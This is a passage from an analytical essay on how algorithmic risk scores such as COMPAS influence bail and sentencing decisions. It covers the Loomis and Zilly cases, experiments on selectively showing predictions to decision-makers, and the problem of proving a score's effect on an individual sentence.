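The university presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and never admitted or rejected anyone on a score alone. This may have limited the scores' influence, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because every application was handled this way. Staff may have ignored the scores, which would have lost the useful information in an accurate score, or they may have kept that information by using the scores but disregarding small differences.

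### Explanations shown to judges

The study of eight judges tested whether an explanation could help them decide how much to trust a tool. The judges came from two states and thought aloud as they decided hypothetical bail cases. They already used the Public Safety Assessment, which gives separate ratings from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and the risk of missing court. A separate chart converts these ratings into recommended conditions of release.

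After each decision, the researchers showed the judge which single changes to the defendant's record would have altered the recommendation. For example, the recommendation might have been milder if the defendant had missed one fewer court date. A recommendation that depends a lot on one minor fact may deserve less trust.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* reports that all eight judges initially mistook these hypothetical changes for real ones. In court, such a mistake could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction he doesn't have. The judges later disregarded the explanations because they had to decide about the actual defendant. The study suggests that legal training contributed, because lawyers learn to ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, not if his record had been different.

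One judge said they would question the tool if a single fact moved the recommendation several steps, which is the reaction the researchers had hoped for. A plain statement that a recommendation depends heavily on one missed court date might therefore work better than a list of alternative records, but the study did not test such a statement. The explanations it tested did not reduce the tool's influence, whether undue or not.

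### Withholding some scores

In Green and Chen's experiment, people's first estimates were more accurate than the tool's in 36% of predictions, and seeing the tool's prediction made nearly a third of those estimates worse. Noti and Chen therefore built a system that shows a prediction only when it is likely to help. A person first estimates a defendant's risk of breaking the terms of release. A second model, trained on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment, then estimates whether the tool's prediction is more accurate than the person's. If so, the person sees it and can revise their estimate.

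They tested this with 1,096 members of the public, who each assessed 50 defendants. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. Any estimate above 30% counts as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms.

| When people saw the tool's prediction | Accuracy | Weight given to it | Violators missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | None | 36% | 53% |
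| Always, after a first estimate | 0.770 | 0.32 | 42% | 38% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 | 44% | 39% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 | 51% | 23% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 | 38% | 20% |

The last row is a theoretical limit, because a court can't know in advance which forecasts are right. In 74% of cases, the second model was right about whether to show the prediction, which was enough to make people more accurate than when they always saw it.

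People relied more on the predictions they saw when the display was selective, giving them a weight of 0.81, compared with 0.32 when they saw every prediction. This may be partly because rare advice seems more valuable. In the group with random display, people who happened to see fewer predictions gave each one more weight.

The system showed the prediction in 37% of cases, so the prediction's average weight across all cases was roughly 0.37 × 0.81, or 0.30, about the same as when people always saw it. But its influence was concentrated in cases where it was more likely to help. Of the remedies tested here, this one comes closest to reducing only undue influence. However, when the second model shows a bad prediction, people are likely to follow that closely too.

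Selective display also changed the kind of errors people made. They wrongly flagged far fewer defendants, but missed more than half of those who broke the terms. A court would have to decide whether these errors were acceptable, record each judge's forecasts, learn when those forecasts tend to be wrong, and explain a second model to defendants. Because the second model is designed only to improve forecasts, it can't show how long a sentence someone deserves.

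A simpler approach is to withhold scores in the middle of the range. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, explain the case for it with a mathematical model. A judge who weighs only the two possible mistakes should jail a defendant when

chance of misconduct > J ÷ (J + R)

Here J is the weight the judge gives to jailing someone who would have behaved well, and R is the weight she gives to releasing someone who then misbehaves. If both are 1, the threshold is 50%. Now suppose a high score implies that she should jail the defendant, and she expects extra blame, B, if she releases him and he misbehaves. Her threshold falls to J ÷ (J + R + B). If B is also 1, the threshold drops to 33%, so she jails a defendant whose risk she puts at 40%, whom she would otherwise have released.

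Withholding the score removes the extra blame but also loses information. The loss is smallest for mid-range scores, because they are the least informative about which choice is better. In the model, withholding them can improve decisions as long as a missing score doesn't itself seem like a recommendation, but this doesn't show that real judges would decide better.

Pennsylvania already does something similar by showing "NA" for defendants whom its tool rates between low and high risk. But one of the eight judges described deferring to scores of 1 and 6, and examining the individual risk factors when the score was 3, 4 or 5. If other judges do the same, withholding middle scores would remove the ones they already look behind, while they would still see the ones they follow most readily.

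### Removing the score from decisions about prison

A court could also withhold the score until the judge has chosen between prison and probation and set the length of any prison term. She could then use it to set the conditions of supervision. With this order, the score couldn't directly anchor the length of the sentence. The judge would decide the sentence without accurate scores as well as inaccurate ones, but *Loomis* already bars judges from using either to determine severity.

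Judges would lose more if the score were removed from the choice between prison and probation, because *Loomis* allows them to use it to divert low-risk offenders and assess whether supervision would be safe. The Dane County trial found no significant difference in errors between bail decisions made with and without an assessment, so the loss in accuracy might be small. Removal could still affect particular groups. In the experiment with 340 judges, those who did not see the risk information were less likely to incarcerate the poorer defendant and more likely to incarcerate the richer one.

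If the score were hidden only from the judge, it would still influence her indirectly, because she would hear recommendations from prosecutors and probation officers who had seen it. To prevent this, the court would have to hide the score from everyone who recommends a sentence.

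## Whether the influence of a score on a sentence can be verified

*Loomis* forbids a judge to use a risk score to decide how severe a sentence should be. An appeals court enforcing that rule has to be able to tell whether a judge who saw the score used it that way.

The influence of a score is the difference between the sentence a judge gave and the one the same judge would have given the same defendant without seeing the score. If a judge imposes 40 months and would otherwise have imposed 36, the score added four months. The court record contains only the 40-month sentence, and nobody observes what the judge would have done without the score. Having her sentence the defendant again from a file without the score would not reliably show this, because she will remember the score and her first sentence. A colleague who has never seen the score might choose a different sentence for unrelated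 reasons, just as the German judges disagreed widely about the same shoplifting file.

The definition must also specify who, besides the judge, doesn't see the score. Loomis's lawyer, Michael Rosenberg, pointed out in his *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2016) that the corrections department expects its staff to work the risk score into the sentence they recommend. The counterfactual sentence could therefore depend on whether the score is hidden only from the judge or from those staff too.

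### The trial judge's two statements

When the trial judge sentenced Loomis in August 2013, he ruled out probation "because of the seriousness of the crime" and because Loomis's history and the risk assessment tools suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. In January 2015, he rejected Loomis's request for a new sentencing hearing and said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the presentence report had not mentioned the tool. He explained that the scores had only reinforced what the other factors suggested.

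The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the assessment "little or no weight". It relied on his later statement to excuse his not having known about the cautions when he passed sentence.

The judge's statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the scores is believable about the denial of probation, but less so about the length of the sentence. Loomis had a long record, and the judge thought he had taken part in a shooting. Many judges would have sent him to prison without seeing a risk score. But the judge could have chosen any total up to seventeen and a half years, and "exactly the same" means that the scores did not change his choice by even a month.

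The judge had also described his use of COMPAS differently five months earlier. Rosenberg's *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015) quotes him as saying at a July 2014 hearing that judges were regularly trained in COMPAS and used it to decide between prison and community supervision. This makes it less likely that he mentioned Loomis's scores only in passing, though it doesn't prove that they affected the sentence.

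The second statement is also weaker evidence because the judge made it while ruling on a challenge to his own sentence. Admitting that the scores had changed the sentence would have supported Loomis's case for a new hearing. As an invented example, suppose that scores affect 40 sentences out of 100. When challenged, all 60 judges whose sentences were unaffected deny any influence, and so do 32 of the other 40, because they are mistaken or reluctant to admit it. Since 32 of the 92 denials are wrong, a denial lowers the chance that the score affected the sentence only from 40% to 35%.

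By the defence's account, the prosecution also changed its position. Rosenberg wrote that it had argued in the trial court that the judge did not rely on COMPAS, but later admitted that he did. If this account is right, the state had already stopped denying that the judge relied on the scores when the Supreme Court found that they had little or no weight.

### How well people explain their own decisions

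Even an honest judge may not know what influenced him. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the standard work on this problem, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on how people explain their own judgments. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied it could have mattered.

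In another experiment, which was more like sentencing, participants read a file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied facts in the file, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. Participants were poor at reporting which facts had affected their ratings, except when they rated her intelligence. Their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had not read the file and were asked what would influence such a rating.

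Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments by inferring a plausible cause, much as an observer would. A judge asked why he sent a man to prison will probably mention a serious crime and a bad record, because those are the usual reasons. Any lawyer reading the file could have given the same explanation, so it may reveal little about how the risk score affected the sentence.

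Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that this conclusion went too far, because participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the materials and so cannot notice what a different version would have done. But Loomis's judge was in the same position, since he had seen the file only with the scores attached. Other psychologists have argued that people's reports of their thoughts at the time are more accurate than their later explanations. If so, the judge's remarks at sentencing, which named the risk tools as a reason for prison, would be better evidence than his statement seventeen months later.

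Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose influences that people would not expect, so their research does not show that judges are always wrong about their reasons. A risk score is an obvious thing for a judge to notice. He may know that he read it and thought it important, but it is much harder for him to know how many months it added to the sentence.

Defenders of the usual approach can reply that an appeal court has to decide whether the stated reasons justify a sentence, whatever went on in the judge's mind. Reasons are public, the defendant can contest them, and no court could function if it had to investigate the psychology behind every sentence. At oral argument, Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not be challenging the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

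The written reasons for Loomis's sentence are a good answer to the complaint that it lacked a justification. They don't establish that the scores had no effect, because they would also have justified many other sentences. The seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record could support five years in confinement as easily as six. Even if a score made the difference between the two, the written reasons might be the same.

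### The case of Paul Zilly

ProPublica reported a case in which a Wisconsin judge said that COMPAS had affected the sentence. Paul Zilly had been convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal of one year in county jail, but COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime. The judge said the risk assessment was about as bad as it could be, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison, followed by three years of supervision.

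Zilly's public defender later called COMPAS's developer, Tim Brennan, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. ProPublica reported that at a hearing in November 2013, the judge said he would probably have given Zilly eighteen months without COMPAS. He then reduced the sentence to that length.

An admission like this is much stronger evidence than a denial. In the invented example with 100 judges, only eight admitted an influence, which was the less convenient answer, and all eight were right. Zilly's judge had also cited the risk assessment before the challenge, when he rejected the plea deal.

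His figure of six months is less certain. He was reconstructing a decision from earlier in the year, after hearing the tool's developer say that it was not meant for sentencing. He might have overestimated the score's effect if he had come to regret using it, or underestimated it, since even eighteen months was longer than the year both sides had agreed on. The case is good evidence that a score lengthened one man's sentence, but it can't show how often that happens.

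### What a defendant has to prove

Wisconsin has a well-developed test for sentences based on inaccurate information. The defendant must first prove by clear and convincing evidence that the information was inaccurate and that the judge actually relied on it. Rosenberg, quoting an earlier ruling, explains that this means showing that the claim is "highly probable or reasonably certain". The state must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless, according to the Wisconsin Court of Appeals in *State v. Michael J. Wegge* (2016).

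An error is harmless here if it did not affect the judge's choice of sentence. The defendant therefore has to show only that the judge used the information, while the state has to prove what the judge would have done without it. In *State v. Larry A. Tiepelman* (2006), the Wisconsin Supreme Court distinguished actual reliance from prejudicial reliance, which is harder to establish, and withdrew conflicting language from several earlier decisions.

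A court can usually assess actual reliance from the transcript, by checking whether the judge gave the information "explicit attention" or "specific consideration". The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing court didn’t rely on inaccurate information* (2015) describes a 2015 case in which the state conceded that the information about four earlier incidents was wrong, because they involved a different victim, but the defendant still lost. At sentencing, the judge had said that the record showed a chronic problem even without the events of 2004 and 2005. He had, in effect, considered the record without those events before anyone appealed, so his remark was better evidence than a denial made after a challenge.

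The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more sceptical of such denials three years before *Loomis*. In *State v. Lamont L. Travis* (2013), a judge had sentenced a man in the mistaken belief that his offence carried a mandatory minimum. The judge later ruled that the sentence would have been the same without the mistake. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Wisconsin Supreme Court sentencing based on inaccurate information is not structural error* (2013), the Supreme Court said that this ruling did not bind it, and focused on the sentencing transcript. It also said that once a judge has relied on inaccurate information, other facts that might have justified the sentence are irrelevant.

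Rosenberg argued that the same reasoning should apply to Loomis, because the judge had mentioned the scores and nobody could now separate their influence from that of the legitimate reasons. He conceded that the judge in *Travis* had repeated his own mistake more often than Loomis's judge mentioned COMPAS.

The court could distinguish the cases because it held that a judge may lawfully consider a COMPAS score, whereas the mandatory minimum in *Travis* did not exist. Since there was no error in Loomis's sentencing, the state did not have to prove that an error was harmless. This explains why Loomis lost, but not why one trial judge's later statement should be better evidence of what caused a sentence than another's.

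Loomis's argument about his sex shows how demanding the first stage can be. The court held that he had not proved that the judge relied on his sex, since the judge had given other reasons for the sentence, even though the judge had also cited scores that took sex into account. A defendant may therefore be able to prove that a judge relied on a score, but not that the judge relied on any particular factor used to calculate it.

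The test also gives judges an incentive to say less. A judge who explains that a high score persuaded her to impose a prison sentence gives the defendant grounds for an appeal. If another judge is equally influenced but mentions only the crime and the record, the defendant has almost nothing to cite on appeal.

A judge who openly disagrees with a score may still be influenced by it. In Samsa's case, COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending as low, but the judge concluded from the needs scores that it was high. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *Sentencing* (2014) reports that the Court of Appeals upheld the judge's freedom to accept parts of the assessment and reject others. The judge might still have given a longer sentence without the low score.

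### Considering a score and relying on it

Two justices who agreed with the result in *Loomis* wrote separately about how judges should treat a score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack thought the main opinion used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. Using dictionary definitions, she wrote that a judge may consider a score, which means to observe, contemplate or weigh it. She thought that relying on a score, which means depending on it or placing full confidence in it, would violate due process.

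A court would struggle to apply this distinction between considering a score and relying on it. A judge who weighs a score along with other factors will sometimes impose a different sentence because of it, or weighing it would be pointless. In those cases the sentence depends on the score, even though she only considered it. If reliance instead means full confidence in the score, almost no judge would count as relying on one, because she can always point to the defendant's record as well.

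Roggensack's wording also doesn't fit well with the older test, which treats "specific consideration" of inaccurate information as evidence that the judge relied on it. Loomis's judge named the risk tools in a sentence that began by explaining why he was ruling out probation. That looks like reliance under the older test, but Roggensack described it as a mention "in passing".

Justice Shirley Abrahamson proposed a duty that appeal courts could check more easily. She would have required a judge who considers a score to evaluate on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the sentence. The defendant would also have something specific to challenge if, for example, the judge wrote that she had discounted a high violence score because it reflected the defendant's youth.

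Trial judges with full calendars would have to evaluate COMPAS, and they might struggle to do it well. In Abrahamson's view, even the state's highest court did not understand the tool. She noted that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining it, but the court refused the offer over her objection.

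The duty would not show how much a score influenced a sentence either. A judge could paste the same paragraph about strengths and weaknesses into every decision, and even one who wrote a thoughtful evaluation might not notice that the score had added three months to the sentence. Abrahamson's rule would still be useful because it would improve the reasons available for review, even if they do not fully explain the sentence.

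### From groups to individuals

Researchers can compare groups of cases instead of relying on judges' accounts of what influenced them. Suppose a court randomly chooses in which cases judges see the score. Judges imprison 40% of the defendants whose scores they see and 30% of the others. If the experiment is large enough to rule out chance, seeing the scores raised the imprisonment rate by 10 percentage points.

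A defendant whom a judge imprisoned after seeing his score will want to know whether he would have avoided prison without it. The chance is at least 25%, since at least 10 of every 40 imprisonments seem to be due to the scores.

Each defendant belongs to one of four types, depending on whether his judge would imprison him after seeing the score and whether the judge would do so without seeing it. The table shows three ways to divide 100 defendants among these types that all produce the same imprisonment rates of 40% and 30%.

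| Type of defendant | Lowest share | Middle case | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison with or without the score | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Prison only if the judge sees the score | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Prison only if she does not see it | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| No prison in either case | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Share of the 40 imprisoned with the score who would otherwise have avoided prison | 25% | 62.5% | 100% |

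In the first column, seeing the score never leads a judge to spare anyone prison, so the 10-point rise comes from 10 more people being imprisoned. In the last column, seeing the score leads judges to imprison 40 more people but spare 30 others, which also produces a 10-point rise. The trial can't distinguish between the columns because it reveals only one outcome for each defendant.

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl (2000) derived general limits of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation*. If p is the imprisonment rate with the score and q is the rate without it, and p is at least as high as q, then

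(p − q) ÷ p ≤ share who would otherwise have avoided prison ≤ (the smaller of p and 1 − q) ÷ p

The lower limit is (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 25%. The upper limit is the smaller of 0.4 and 0.7, divided by 0.4, which is 100%. The answer is exactly 25% only if the score never keeps anyone out of prison. There is good reason to doubt that, because both the experiment with 340 judges and the research in Virginia found effects in opposite directions for different defendants.

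The lower limit exceeds 50% only if the imprisonment rate with the score is more than twice the rate without it. If judges imprison 30% of defendants without the score, they would have to imprison more than 60% with it for these figures alone to show that the score more likely than not affected an imprisoned defendant. "Clear and convincing" has no agreed percentage, but if it meant 75%, the rate would have to more than quadruple, which is impossible when it starts at 30%.

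Dividing the defendants into more similar groups can narrow the range. Suppose half of them have long records, and judges imprison 72% of this group when they see the score and 60% when they don't. Among the half with short records, judges imprison 8% when they see the score and none when they don't. The overall rates are still 40% and 30%, but the share of imprisoned defendants who would otherwise have avoided prison now lies between 25% and 60%.

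The result is far more precise for a defendant with a short record. No judge who had not seen a score imprisoned such a defendant, so if he went to prison after the judge saw his score, the score was almost certainly the reason. For defendants with a long record, the share of prison sentences due to the score is between 17% and 56%. Group data can therefore show that a score caused an individual sentence, but only when that sentence is practically never given without a score.

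These limits are correct only if the imprisonment rates are exact. With 500 defendants in each group, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true lower limit could be well above or below 25%. Smaller groups, such as defendants with short records, would have wider margins.

The same difficulty applies to sentence length. If sentences average three months longer when judges see the score, the score may have added three months to every sentence, or thirty months to one sentence in ten and nothing to the rest.

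### Evidence a court could collect

The best evidence of a score's influence on an individual sentence would come from a judge who wrote down and sealed her intended sentence before she saw the score. If she wrote down 36 months and then imposed 40, the court would have a record of the change. The score would have to be the only new information she received in between, because a victim's statement or the defendant's apology could also have changed her mind.

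Judges may also change a sentence because they think about it again. To measure this, the court could ask them to reconsider some randomly chosen cases without opening a score. If their sentences typically moved by three months in those cases, a four-month change after opening a score would be weak evidence that the score affected a particular defendant's sentence, while a two-year change would be stronger evidence.

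A judge could defeat the procedure by guessing the score from the defendant's age and record and allowing for it in her first sentence. She could also refuse to revise that sentence, to avoid appearing influenced. Writing down a first sentence may also make her more attached to it and so reduce the score's influence, in which case the procedure would understate the score's influence in ordinary cases.

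Electronic logs could show when a judge opened the score, which is most useful for ruling out direct influence. If the log shows that she fixed the sentence on Monday and first opened the score on Tuesday, the score can't have affected her choice. If she opened it first, the log shows only that it might have. The log couldn't rule out influence if she had already read a printed copy or heard the prosecutor mention the result, as happened in Loomis's case.

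Randomly withholding scores, as in the example with the four types, measures their average effect across a court, but judges may behave differently during the experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows how this could mislead researchers. In one of its models, a judge follows a tool more often the more regularly she sees it.

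Suppose a judge's imprisonment rate would rise by 20 percentage points if she always followed the tool. When she disagrees with it, she follows it 50% of the time if she sees it in every case, but only 30% of the time if she sees it in half of them. Showing it in every case would raise her imprisonment rate by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, but a trial that withheld it in half of her cases would underestimate the effect as 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. In another of their models, judges respond less as they see more high-risk predictions, so the trial overestimates the effect.

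Raji and Liu ran simulations based on the bail trial in Dane County, where a single judge saw the assessment in alternate cases. For some groups of defendants, the estimated effect changed by a factor of up to ten depending on how the cases with and without scores were divided among the simulated judges. The simulations assume that judges behave as the models predict, so they show only how large the problem could be. The original researchers had found no sign that one case affected the next, but their test rearranged the order of the cases and would have missed an effect that depends on how often the judge sees the assessment overall.

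A court could reduce this problem by showing scores to some judges in all their cases and to others in none. It would need many judges, because with only a few, ordinary differences in severity could look like an effect of the scores. Random withholding could also fail if prosecutors still knew the score, or if judges treated a missing score as a sign of low risk.

Researchers can also look for a pattern in one judge's past sentences by comparing defendants just above and just below a score boundary, as in the Virginia research. COMPAS suits this method because judges see the score but not the sum behind it. In Northpointe's comparison group for violence, the eighth decile starts at −1.2, so a defendant with a sum of −1.21 scores 7 (medium risk) and one with −1.19 scores 8 (high risk). If a judge regularly gives longer sentences to defendants just above the boundary than to those just below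 it, the score or its label is the likely reason.

Few judges would hear enough cases for this comparison. If sentences for similar defendants had a standard deviation of 12 months, detecting a three-month difference with 80% reliability would take about 250 defendants on each side of the boundary. The comparison would also miss the score's influence on a judge who ignored the labels and gave every point on the scale the same weight, because a single point might change her sentences by only a few weeks. Even a clear pattern would show only how a judge usually responds to scores, and she might have ignored the score in the case under appeal.

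A defendant can't produce any of this evidence. The court would have to keep the sealed sentences and the logs, and the corrections department or Northpointe would have to release the sums. Once a defendant shows that a judge relied on inaccurate information, Wisconsin already makes the state prove the error was harmless. It could apply a similar rule to the ban on using scores to set severity. When a judge cites a score in explaining a prison term, the state would then have to prove that the term would have been the same without it. A sealed first sentence would often be enough. Without one, the state would usually have to rely on the judge's account.
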